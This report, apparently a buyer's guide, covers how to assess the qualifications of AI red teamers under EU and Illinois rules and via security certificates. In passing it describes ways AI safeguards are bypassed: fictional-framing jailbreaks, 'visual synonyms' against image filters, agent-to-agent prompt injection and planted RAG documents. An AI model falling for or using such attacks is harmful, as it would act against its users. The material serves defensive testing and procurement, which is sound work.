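# How Buyers Can Check the Expertise of AI Red Teamers

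## Who tests AI models for a fee, and what a buyer can check

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with permission, to find harmful behaviour or security flaws before others do. Before red teaming was applied to AI, military planners used it to look for weak points in their own decisions, and computer security firms then adapted it, as Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) recount in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, describes the AI version as trying many different prompts on a model and watching for harmful content.

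A tester is the person who carries out or grades the attacks. Much of the work consists of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request its developer trained or configured it to refuse. AI agents, which read emails or web pages and act on a user's behalf, are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads to try to make it act against the user's wishes. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the testing of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Testers found that "visual synonyms", descriptions of an innocent thing that looks like a forbidden one, got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures. OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

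When an attack like that succeeds, the buyer hardly needs to know who thought of it, because anyone with access can try the same prompt again. Failed attacks are harder to interpret. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares red teaming to hiring people to break into a bank vault, where a break-in demonstrates a weakness and a vault that stays locked is some evidence of good security. The strength of that evidence depends on the testers' skill. The main reason to check who the testers are is that a clean report from unskilled testers is very weak evidence of security, but looks the same on paper as one from experts.

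### Who sells the work

Many of the sellers are security consultancies that have added AI to the tests they already ran on websites and networks. KoreLogic, for instance, offers jailbreaking and prompt injection alongside traditional attacks on web applications, and a separate service for AI agents. The *AI Security Landscape*, a directory of products and services kept by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, has 39 entries under red teaming. The directory is incomplete, and OWASP doesn't endorse the products and services it lists. Forrester, an analyst firm, tells buyers in *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* to expect to pay from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for a full assessment.

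Specialist evaluators in biology and chemistry test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. They often measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with the model's help than with ordinary public tools. Developers also recruit scientists directly. According to Ahmad and colleagues, scientists helped OpenAI examine how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments.

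Contest and bounty platforms pay for results instead of time, and are usually open to anyone who meets the entry rules. Labelling companies supply AI developers with large numbers of contract workers to write, rate and correct data, and can assign some of those workers to attack models. Many of these workers are generalists, recruited without a qualification in the field under test. A specialist has training or work experience in that field.

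Zhang and colleagues sort the workforce by pay, expertise and relationship with the organiser. Companies employ or contract domain experts for their knowledge. Outsourced contractors earn an hourly or per-task rate and typically follow set guidelines. Gig workers are paid by the task and often start with less expertise, though they can build it up. Volunteers are unpaid. These categories don't simply rank testers from best to worst. *Reality Check*, a 2025 paper on AI evaluation, argues for "public red teaming", in which people with no experience of adversarial testing look for failures that experts may not anticipate, such as those that appear only in another language or culture.

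The market has no common minimum standard for red teamers' expertise. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and the rest automated. Some organisers stated no requirement for participants' expertise, while others asked for licensed professionals or security practitioners. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing about the testers from seeing "red teaming" on a quotation.

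### Attack skill and domain judgment

Buyers need red teamers with two abilities, which often belong to different people. Attack skill is the ability to make a model or agent do what its safeguards should prevent. Domain judgment is the ability to tell whether an answer is correct, complete and dangerous in a field such as virology or exploit writing (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

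Suppose an auction house configures its chatbot never to price a customer's violin. An experienced jailbreaker spends an afternoon on it and gets a price by asking for a letter between two fictional dealers. The jailbreaker has found a real flaw but can't tell whether the price is reasonable. A violin dealer with thirty years' experience would see at once that the chatbot has mistaken a factory copy for an Italian original. But when testing the chatbot alone, the dealer asks politely, is refused each time, and reports that the safeguard works.

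With violins, the damage is some embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. The same gap matters far more in serious cyber attack and CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), which this report calls high-severity domains. One missed finding there could contribute to mass harm. A grader without domain judgment can raise the alarm over confident-sounding nonsense or approve a dull-looking paragraph that supplies the one step an attacker was missing.

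Ahmad and colleagues already made much the same distinction, listing people with expertise in adversarial testing or in a relevant domain among possible outside testers. They also expected the work to become more demanding for both groups. As models reason better about difficult subjects, a person needs to know more to judge how risky an answer is, and as models become more robust, jailbreaking them takes more effort.

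A buyer can have a jailbreaker and a dealer work as a pair instead of finding both abilities in one person, provided that the dealer sees the answers the jailbreaker extracts. A contract can easily leave out this requirement. Sometimes a language model, called an LLM judge, grades the answers instead of a person. The survey by CSET included 18 tools that can run tests directly against a model, and more than half of those had AI scorers. None of the tools offered explicit infrastructure for human scoring, and their documentation did not discuss how reliable the AI scores were. A buyer who has paid for specialists should ask which person or AI system grades the answers.

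### Four questions to put to any signal

Competence itself is hard to observe before the work begins, so buyers look at signals. A signal of expertise is a fact about a tester that a buyer can check and that is more common among competent testers than among others. CSET mentions education, career experience, research impact and reputation in the community, and calls such signals noisy, which is fair. Some are much noisier than others, and four questions help to sort them:

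1. Can a third party confirm it?
2. Does it belong to the named person who will do the work?
3. Is it relevant to this test?
4. How much more common is it among competent testers than among others?

A buyer can easily confirm a certificate that the issuer will verify, a published paper or a public contest ranking. Confidential work is harder to confirm, though it may well be a red teamer's best. A claim to have "tested frontier models for a leading laboratory" is weak evidence until someone at the laboratory confirms it.

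It can be hard to tell which work a candidate did personally, because teams win prizes, papers have long author lists, and several people can share one account on a bounty platform. A buyer can reasonably ask the candidate which part was theirs and then ask detailed questions about it.

Which credentials are relevant depends on the system and the harm. A doctorate in virology, for example, is no evidence that someone can hijack an email assistant. Even a directly relevant figure, such as the share of a tester's attacks that succeeded in an earlier project, is hard to interpret without knowing the instructions the tester was given. Feffer and colleagues kept the attacker and the attack method fixed and changed only the instructions. They built 45 versions from five real sets of instructions, generated 100 attacks from each, and ran them against five models, 22,500 attacks in all. Success rates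 were higher when the instructions gave examples of harm and lower when they explicitly defined it. Rates were also higher with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. The attackers were language models, so the size of the effect on human testers is a guess. Still, a success rate on a CV probably reflects the instructions as well as the person, and two candidates' rates from different projects are not comparable.

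### How much a certificate changes the odds

Buyers most easily skip the fourth question, which is easiest to understand with numbers. All the figures here are invented.

Take 1,000 candidates, of whom 20% are competent. Among the competent, 60% hold a certain certificate. Among the rest, 15% hold it too, perhaps because the exam rewards memory. That makes 120 competent holders (60% of 200) and 120 holders who are not competent (15% of 800). In probabilities:

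P(competent, given the certificate) = (0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.12) = 50%

The certificate raises the chance that a person is competent from 20% to 50%, but a buyer who treats every holder as competent will still be wrong half the time. If the exam were harder to pass without the skill, so that only 3% of the others held the certificate, there would still be 120 competent holders but only 24 others. The chance would then be 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.024), or about 83%. This improvement comes entirely from fewer people passing without the skill, since competent people are no more likely to hold the certificate than before.

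The pool matters as well:

| Competent share of the pool | Competent people who hold it | Others who hold it | Chance that a holder is competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 60% | 3% | 83% |
| 5% | 60% | 15% | 17% |
| 50% | 60% | 15% | 80% |

The same certificate should give a buyer much less confidence that a tester is skilled when many newcomers have entered the market (the 5% row) than when somebody has already screened the candidates.

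To combine signals, a buyer can divide the share of competent people who have a signal by the share of other people who have it, then multiply the starting odds by the result. Here, 60% divided by 15% is 4, so starting odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 1, which is the 50% above. A second signal of the same strength would raise the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, but only if the two signals are independent both among competent people and among the rest. Two exams that draw on the same course are not independent, and if everyone who passes the first also passes the second, the second adds no information.

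A buyer also learns little from the absence of a certificate. Of the 200 competent candidates in the original example, 80 do not hold it, so a buyer who requires it rejects 40% of the competent candidates.

Nobody publishes the rates at which competent and incompetent people obtain these signals, and an exam's pass rate combines the two groups. A buyer can make a rough estimate by asking how someone who could not do the job might still have obtained the signal. The rate among such people is probably high if they could get it by paying for a course and attending, and probably low if nobody can think of a way short of copying another person's work.

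### The firm and the people it sends

Even strong evidence of expertise helps only if it is about the person who does the testing, and buyers generally see the firm's reputation first. A firm may have earned that reputation through three researchers, one of whom has left and two of whom now mostly give talks, while the tester on the contract could be someone who joined last month.

OWASP (2026) listed five former sponsors of its AI security project that larger companies had bought, including Lakera, now part of Check Point, and SPLX, now part of Zscaler. A team may well stay intact after a takeover, but the continued use of its brand doesn't prove that it did.

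Banks have dealt with this problem for longer. Financial supervisors in Europe run programmes in which outside teams attack a bank's live systems, and their purchasing rules distinguish between the testing company and its staff. The Dutch central bank, DNB, wants a portfolio of comparable earlier assignments "for the staff assigned to the test", a core team of three, and insurance against misconduct. The ECB (2025) asks firms that gather intelligence on likely attackers for copies of appropriate certifications, and for adequate replacements if a team member drops out. The European Commission (2025) requires external testers to provide at least five references, and the intelligence team assigned to a test to include a manager with at least five years' experience. These rules were not written for AI models, but the distinction between company and staff still applies. The EU's Code of Practice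 has its own list of qualifications for AI model testers.

The seller and the buyer may disagree about whether a replacement is adequate. Two contract terms prevent most of these disputes. The first is a schedule that names every tester and grader, with the evidence offered for each. The second allows the firm to replace a named person only with the buyer's written approval, based on evidence of the same standard, and counts passing work to a subcontractor as a replacement. Firms can fairly object that people fall ill and launch dates move, but a short list of reserves approved by the buyer in advance usually meets this objection. It also helps if the final report records who ran and who graded each part, since otherwise the buyer cannot tell whether the firm kept to the schedule.

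### What OWASP tells buyers to look for

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, published on 4 February 2026, is the closest thing to a standard checklist. It covers firms that sell testing or automated tools, and it separates simple systems, such as chatbots, from advanced ones, such as agents that call other software.

*Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, a trade press article from Help Net Security, gives a fairly full account of OWASP's criteria. Good signs include attacks that run over several turns of conversation and that the buyer can reproduce, custom tests that turn up new findings, and reports that connect technical failures to their effects on the business. OWASP also expects a human to verify high-severity findings. Warning signs include stock jailbreaks passed off as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete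 coverage, and, for agents, tests that check only the model's text and ignore its actions. Buyers should refuse scores whose calculation the vendor will not explain, and should get specific answers on how long the vendor keeps their data and whether it passes any to other model providers.

Nearly all of this concerns methods, tools and reporting. It covers the testers themselves mainly by requiring human verification, and as Help Net Security describes it, that requirement doesn't specify any qualifications for the person. Any careful person can verify that a chatbot leaks discount codes, but a generalist's sign-off adds very little to a finding about a chatbot's answer on a pathogen.

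Two weeks after the guide came out, the German testing firm usd published a critique, *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026). Its consultants call the guide solid but too general in places, and object that it gives automated tools too much prominence over experienced people. The firm sells the services of experienced people, so it has a commercial interest in that objection. The consultants also draw a useful test from the guide, that a provider should be able to explain clearly how the risks in a complex system arise and how it tests for them. A buyer can ask the named tester, instead of the sales team, for this explanation, and have the same person reproduce one of the firm's sample findings while the buyer watches.

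## Tester qualifications in the EU Code of Practice

OWASP's guide leaves buyers to decide what makes a tester qualified. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains a short but fairly specific official answer. Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025. For the most powerful models, the chapter's Appendix 3.4 covers evaluation teams in general, and Appendix 3.5 covers evaluators from outside the company.

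### Whom the Code binds

The Code is based on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 55 of the Act puts extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could harm society on a large scale. The Code's Safety and Security chapter gives these companies a way to show that they meet those duties. It requires them to assess four high-severity risks for every such model: CBRN weapons, large-scale cyber attack, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people or of powerful individuals.

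Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

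The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to request information, demand access to models and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that models already on the market have until 2027 to comply.

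The chapter's duties fall on the model's provider, which will presumably write them into its contracts with testers. A bank that hires a firm to attack the bank's customer chatbot has no duties under the chapter, and neither does the firm. Anyone can still use the chapter's list of qualifications. CSET expected the chapter to influence what people ask of AI developers outside the EU as well. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, has published an example safety framework that anyone may copy, with a section on qualified evaluation teams. A buyer who finds such a section in a developer's framework should ask who is on the team, because the developer may have copied the wording from a template.

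### The list in Appendix 3.4

Appendix 3.4 applies to the teams that carry out a provider's model evaluations, which include red teaming, question sets, uplift studies and several other methods. Each team must "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge" of the risk it is testing. This comes close to requiring attack skill and domain judgment, but technical expertise is broader than attack skill. Someone with the technical expertise to build excellent benchmarks may never have bypassed a safeguard.

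The appendix then gives three "indicative qualifications" for either kind of knowledge:

1. A PhD, peer-reviewed and recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, as long as it is relevant to the risk.
2. Having designed or developed a method of evaluating models for that risk. The method must be published, and it must also be either peer-reviewed or widely used.
3. Three years' work in a field directly relevant to the risk. If the field is new, equivalent experience is enough, either from studying the field or from working in another whose knowledge transfers directly.

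These qualifications differ a good deal in how strongly they signal expertise. Designing an evaluation method that other people use is hard to do without understanding the subject. A buyer can look up the publication, but still has to ask which part of the work was the candidate's. A doctorate is just as easy to confirm, but the buyer has to check whether it is relevant, since someone with a biology PhD may have spent ten years working with dangerous viruses or written a thesis on sleep in fruit flies.

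Three years' work experience is the weakest of the three qualifications because it measures time spent, and many people hold a job for three years without becoming good at it. The allowance for new fields is still sensible. When the Code came out, very few people could have spent three years attacking AI agents, and a strict rule would have excluded experienced web security testers who had just started doing so.

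The list does not mention security certificates, bounty payments or competition results. A provider could still offer them as evidence of "equivalent" experience, and for a self-taught attacker they may be the best evidence available.

The rest of Appendix 3.4 covers the team's resources. A team should have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. It should also have relevant information, such as past test results and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts). The appendix gives 20 business days as enough time for most risks and methods. A team's qualifications matter less without these conditions, because even an excellent team may find no more than a poor one if it has only three days and a heavily guarded model.

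Under the Code, a provider that engages outside evaluators may rely on the evaluators' own assurances that they have adequate staff. This does not excuse the provider from checking qualifications, but in practice staffing and qualifications overlap, because a firm with too few virologists is not adequately staffed. A buyer whose contract includes a schedule of named testers does not have to rely on the firm's assurances.

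### Outside evaluators and the 20-day search

Under Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's Code, a provider's own tests are not enough. It must also bring in independent external evaluators, meaning people or organisations with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. They need to satisfy three requirements:

1. They have significant domain expertise for the risk, and they are technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations.
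2. They have appropriate information security protocols.
3. They have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if they need access to any.

Only the opening requirement of Appendix 3.5 concerns competence, and it is stricter than the list in Appendix 3.4. Under that list, a doctorate alone can count as an indicative qualification for a team member, but an outside evaluator needs significant domain expertise, technical skill and experience of evaluating models. Appendix 3.5 gives no number of years and no examples, so a provider has to judge what counts as "significant". The Appendix 3.4 list probably applies to outside teams as well, because their evaluations must comply with all of Appendix 3.

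An evaluator can be an individual or an organisation. A firm can presumably meet the requirement by employing a virologist and a jailbreaker, whereas a freelancer would need both kinds of expertise. Appendix 3.5 has no rule about replacing the people whose expertise qualified the firm.

A provider can do without outside evaluators in two situations. One is when its model is no more dangerous than an earlier model that qualifies as a safe point of comparison. The provider must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and that the provider foresees no materially different way the harm could occur.

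The other is that the provider looked for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. It must have started the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

This exemption is reasonable in principle, since few people know both pathogens and language models well, and some of them work for governments or competitors. But 20 business days is only four weeks, and the Code gives it as an example, not a minimum. A provider that offers a low fee, or posts the call where virologists are unlikely to see it, could easily end up with no suitable applicants. Someone checking the search would want to know where the call appeared, what fee it offered, who applied and why the provider turned them down.

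The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, does the checking. Each signatory sends it a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. If the provider used outside evaluators, it must explain its choice in the report in terms of the qualification criteria and include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows. If it used none, it must justify the exemption in the report.

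The public may see much less, because signatories publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. After release, however, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe. They must also publish their criteria for assessing evaluators' applications, which a smaller buyer can reuse.

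### Three candidates

Suppose three people apply to test whether a provider's new model would help someone make a biological weapon.

The virologist has a doctorate and eleven years of experience in a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, but has never attacked a model. The jailbreaker left school at eighteen, has spent four years breaking chatbots and agents for paying clients, and knows no biology. The labeller has spent three years at a labelling company, rating chatbot answers for insults, scams and advice on self-harm.

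| Candidate | As a member of a team (Appendix 3.4) | As a sole outside evaluator (Appendix 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist | Passes | Fails |
| Jailbreaker | Probably passes | Fails |
| Labeller | Passes only on a very loose reading | Fails |

The virologist has two of the listed qualifications, the doctorate and the years of work, but when working alone lacks experience in evaluating models. Neither qualification would count in a test of cyberattacks.

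The jailbreaker's four years of paid attacks could well be "equivalent research or engineering experience", but the experience has to be relevant to the systemic risk, which in this case is biological weapons. The more persuasive reading of "relevant" includes jailbreaking skill, because Appendix 3.3 requires providers to test whether their safeguards hold up under adversarial pressure, with jailbreaking as one of its examples, and somebody on the team has to know how to do that. A narrower reading would exclude the jailbreaker, since knowing how to hijack a shopping assistant has nothing to do with biological weapons. The jailbreaker would have a stronger case after publishing an attack method that other testers had adopted for testing biological risks, because the list accepts a widely used method from a person without a degree.

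The labeller can qualify only through the three years of work, so the result depends on how broadly one defines the field. The labeller has three years in "AI safety" but none in biological weapons. The words "directly relevant" count against any argument from a seller that AI safety testing is a new field and that rating answers gives a person directly transferable knowledge. So does an interpretive rule at the front of the chapter, under which signatories read every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A person who can neither get past the safeguards nor tell whether an answer about a pathogen is right would probably do little to serve that aim.

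Still, no one has to read the list strictly until the AI Office asks. The list is "indicative," so each qualification is only evidence. A provider may pick someone who has none of them, and having one doesn't automatically make a tester good enough. This flexibility is useful because a rigid list would exclude some of the best attackers, who are often self-taught. But it will also make it difficult for the AI Office to call a team unqualified if the provider has written a plausible explanation.

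"Equivalent" raises a similar problem. The Code's glossary does not define it. A doctorate takes several years of research, which experts in the field then examine and can reject. Experience that has not been examined this way may be just as valuable, but a buyer has less reason to trust it. A buyer can compare the two fairly by asking which independent expert has checked the candidate's work.

The word "combine" in Appendix 3.4 applies to the team as a whole, and the appendix sets no proportions. Its wording would allow one virologist and one engineer to lead forty labellers who read nearly all of the model's answers. The appendix also does not require the virologist to review the answers obtained by jailbreaking.

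Appendix 3.2 closes part of this gap. It requires a provider to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might realistically misuse the model. Three virologists with excellent qualifications but no skill at attacking models would probably fall short. Because this requirement is about skill, a buyer can test it directly, for example by giving the team an older model with known weaknesses and counting how many it finds.

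### What developers disclose about their testers

OpenAI began using outside red teamers with DALL-E 2 in 2022, well before the Code existed. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the company first decided which risks to examine and then assembled a group to suit them. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cyber security and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, experience of misinformation and of bias in images mattered more. The makeup of a group could vary by profession, education, age, gender, location and language.

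The paper sets no minimum qualification for any of these testers, and it lists their backgrounds among the details that a developer "might choose to disclose". It also warns that red teamers often have research or business interests of their own, and that early access to a model can give them an unfair advantage. The Code only partly addresses this problem. Its test of independence is whether the evaluator depends on the provider, and someone could pass it while still hoping to profit from early access.

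*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems for how much they disclosed. The reports dated from 2023 to early 2025 and came from both developers and outside organisations. Twelve gave some detail of the evaluators' expertise, such as domain knowledge or accreditation. Only three gave the evaluators' background, which includes their track record of conducting evaluations. Appendix 3.5 now requires experience of this kind. The reports averaged 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 for disclosing how evaluators were chosen and paid, and 17 of the 20 scored zero.

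These figures are older than the Code, so they cannot show whether signatories have improved. The scores also measure only how fully a report described something, so a report could score well by openly describing a weak team.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what such reports should contain. It has 28 criteria, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. One covers the people who grade a model's written answers. To earn half a point, a report must give the graders' specific qualifications, such as "microbiology PhD", and any institutional affiliation. To earn the full point, it must also give the number of graders and explain how the evaluator recruited them. The report can leave out anything likely to identify an individual.

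Under the standard, the report should also give the qualifications of the people who wrote the marking scheme, if the evaluator wrote its own. It should state how far the graders agreed with one another. If an LLM judge did the grading, the report should state whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts and, if so, who the experts were and how many took part.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for sets of test questions in chemistry and biology, and they expect many of its criteria to matter for red teaming without being sufficient for it. For instance, no criterion covers the attack skill of the person who wrote the jailbreaks. Like the scores in *Audit Cards*, STREAM also assesses only the reporting, so a developer that disclosed using unqualified graders would get full marks for the disclosure.

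A developer may also have good reasons to publish little. Detailed accounts of a weapons test can help people who want to cause harm, so STREAM lets a developer give sensitive details to an independent third party and publish that party's statement instead. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, notes that several developers already share many details with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. A report that omits the testers' qualifications therefore doesn't prove that they were unqualified, but it leaves the buyer unable to tell. A prospective customer with a large enough contract can ask for the missing details under a confidentiality agreement.

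Other groups have begun to measure developers against the Code, including developers that did not sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, and four of them (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) are not on the Commission's list of signatories. The institute's summary of the appendices describes the necessary expertise as "academic or professional", which is looser than the original because the original also asks for experience of evaluating models. A seller who claims to meet "the EU standard" may mean this looser version, so buyers have reason to ask for the evidence under each requirement of Appendix 3.5.

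### Auditors under Illinois law

Illinois has gone furthest among US states in regulating the outsiders who check AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The comparable laws in California and New York require no audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

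The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", but its definitions section does not explain the phrase. According to the same sentence, competence includes experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. A firm could meet this hiring requirement with specialists it engaged two years ago for a different client, and the Act has no separate rule about the qualifications of the people who do the audit. Unlike the EU's Code, the Act gives no examples of qualifications, such as a doctorate or a number of years of experience.

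The audit also differs from red teaming. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's requirements on safety frameworks and reporting, and does not have to attack the model. A good auditor might therefore have no experience of writing jailbreaks. Illinois requires developers to summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to give those evaluators' qualifications.

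Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first. Traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. With few firms to choose from, developers could be tempted to accept a limited record as "demonstrated competence", especially as the deadline approaches and a first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

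The Act has stronger rules on naming people. The auditor's report must list everyone who took part and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a copy, with redactions where needed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If the names are not redacted, anyone can look up those people's previous work.

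## OffSec's AI red teaming exam and other security certificates

The EU's list of indicative qualifications includes no security certificates, but testers can now earn several that focus on attacking AI systems. OffSec, the training company behind Kali Linux (an operating system for security testers), launched a course called AI-300 on 31 March 2026 and opened its exam on 15 July. People who pass earn the OffSec AI Red Teamer (OSAI) certificate. A CV that dates this certificate before 15 July 2026 is therefore wrong, perhaps deliberately.

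OffSec (2026) divides the course into 11 modules. Students first learn to find the AI components in a company's network, and then to attack agents, including groups of agents that pass work to one another. Another module covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers. An attacker who can plant a document in that collection may be able to control the answer. Other modules cover the outside tools a model can use, the datasets and ready-made models a company downloads, and the servers everything runs on. OffSec expects the material to take 50 to 100 hours and aims it at people who already work in security.

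### How the OSAI exam works

Candidates have 24 hours to break into a simulated company network and another 24 to hand in a written report. OffSec puts ten machines on the network, two of which have no weaknesses and are there for realism. There are two ways in, each leading through three machines to the domain controller, the server that manages accounts and permissions for the whole network. Once inside, candidates can also reach a separate machine with an AI weakness.

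The exam has 100 points, and the pass mark is 75. A machine with an AI weakness is worth 15 points, one with a traditional weakness 10, and the domain controller 5. For the points to add up, four of the six machines on the two routes must have AI weaknesses. That makes five AI targets worth 75 points in total, with 25 points for everything else. A candidate who took every traditional target and three AI targets would fail with 70 points, so even an experienced penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their networks) must score on at least four of the five AI targets to pass.

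The points also depend on the report. Candidates must record every step and command, with screenshots, so that a competent reader could repeat the attack by copying and pasting. OffSec may award no points for a poorly documented attack, and it accepts no additions after submission. Buyers want similarly thorough documentation from a tester, since a finding that nobody can reproduce is hard to fix.

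An OffSec employee supervises the exam remotely. Within ten business days, candidates receive only a pass or fail result, so a buyer can't tell a narrow pass from a perfect score.

OffSec's *AI-300* course page lists a starting price of $1,749. Candidates who pass receive two titles, OSAI and OSAI+, according to OffSec's course FAQ. OSAI never expires, but OSAI+ expires after three years unless the holder completes one of three kinds of continuing education. Someone could truthfully claim OSAI in 2036 based on what they knew in 2026, so a buyer should look for OSAI+ and check its date.

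A buyer can verify the certificate by asking the tester for the link to the digital version, which OffSec issues through Accredible, and comparing the name with the one in the contract. OffSec's *Academic Policy* also allows the company to disclose a person's status to anyone who asks. The same policy makes exam reports confidential, so a buyer can't ask to read one. The buyer can get similar evidence by having the tester do a short trial on a deliberately flawed system and write a report on it.

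### Practical exams and multiple-choice exams

Hack The Box, another training company, launched its Certified Offensive AI Expert (COAE) two days after OffSec's course. According to Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026), candidates spend seven days assessing a simulated company's AI systems and must submit a professional report. The scope includes data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. The exam comes with an annual subscription. *Hack The Box Academy Pricing 2026*, from the rival training site HackerDNA, puts separate vouchers for Hack The Box's expert-level exams at about $350.

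EC-Council's *Exam Blueprint v1* lists 65 multiple-choice questions and only five practical ones for its Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP) exam. If every question counts equally, a candidate could score 93% without attempting a practical task. The pass mark ranges from 60% to 85%, depending on the difficulty of each version of the exam, according to EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* page, so a candidate with a good memory might pass without attacking anything. EC-Council also requires two years' work in information security, but waives this for people who attend its official training. It sets no standard price beyond a $100 application fee. Fast Lane, a reseller, charges $2,999 for a five-day online course, according to its own *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)* page.

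GIAC, whose certificates accompany courses from the training company SANS, has two exams with similar names. The GIAC AI Penetration Tester (GAIPT) is for people who attack AI systems. GIAC sells this exam only with the course until 9 February 2027, when it goes on general sale. The GIAC Offensive AI Analyst (GOAA) is mainly for people who use AI to attack other targets, for instance by writing phishing emails or faking a voice. A buyer who wants someone to try hijacking an AI customer-service agent needs the skills covered by the GAIPT, but could easily accept the GOAA by mistake.

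GIAC advertises both exams as hands-on, but it describes the GOAA as a mix of multiple-choice and practical questions. A buyer should therefore ask about the proportions before treating either exam as purely practical.

The OffSec Certified Professional (OSCP) is older and more general than OffSec's AI red teaming exam. In the current version, OSCP+, candidates attack three separate machines and a small company network, and need 70 of 100 points to pass. OffSec says the exam is meant to test whether people can find and exploit vulnerabilities, and its published structure includes no AI targets.

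| Certificate | Exam | Supervised | What the candidate mostly does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAI (OffSec) | 24 hours, practical, plus a report | Yes | Attacks AI systems inside a company network |
| COAE (Hack The Box) | 7 days, practical, with a report | No, according to one holder | Attacks AI systems and the models themselves |
| COASP (EC-Council) | 6 hours, 65 multiple-choice and 5 practical questions | Yes | Answers questions about attacks on AI systems |
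| GAIPT (GIAC) | Includes practical tasks | Yes | Attacks AI applications and agents |
| GOAA (GIAC) | 2 hours, 56 questions, some of them practical | Yes | Uses AI to attack people and ordinary systems |
| OSCP+ (OffSec) | 23 hours 45 minutes, practical, plus a report | Yes | Breaks into ordinary computers and networks |

The COAE holder in *Retex* is Felix Billières, a penetration tester who writes as Elliot Belt. An unsupervised week gives candidates time for the slow, patient work that many real projects require, but it also makes it easier for a friend to do some of the work. *Academy Certifications*, by Diablo, explains that buyers can confirm that Hack The Box issued a certificate by entering the holder's name and certificate number on the company's website. This check doesn't show who completed the exam.

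### What carries over from ordinary penetration testing

A buyer may well meet candidates who hold OSCP and have just started testing AI. OffSec's *OSCP to OSAI* (2026) argues that much of their skill carries over. OffSec sells both courses and benefits if OSCP holders buy the second, but Belt, who came to AI from ordinary penetration testing, reports much the same.

Penetration testers already know how to map an unfamiliar system and look for places where one part trusts another too readily. In an ordinary network, they break into one computer and use it to reach the next. With AI agents, they might hijack an agent that reads incoming email and have it pass instructions to a second agent with access to the payment system. Prompt injection also resembles an old attack on websites, because in both the system treats a stranger's input as instructions. In the older attack, someone types database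 commands into a form and the site runs them.

Repetition matters far more when testing AI, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, whereas an attack on ordinary software generally works or fails the same way each time. If an injection succeeds in one attempt out of ten, a penetration tester who tries it only once or twice will usually miss it. Assuming the attempts are independent, the chance of missing it is about 35% after ten attempts (0.9^10) and about 4% after 30. A buyer can ask candidates how many times they repeat a failed attack, and should be wary of anyone who finds the question odd.

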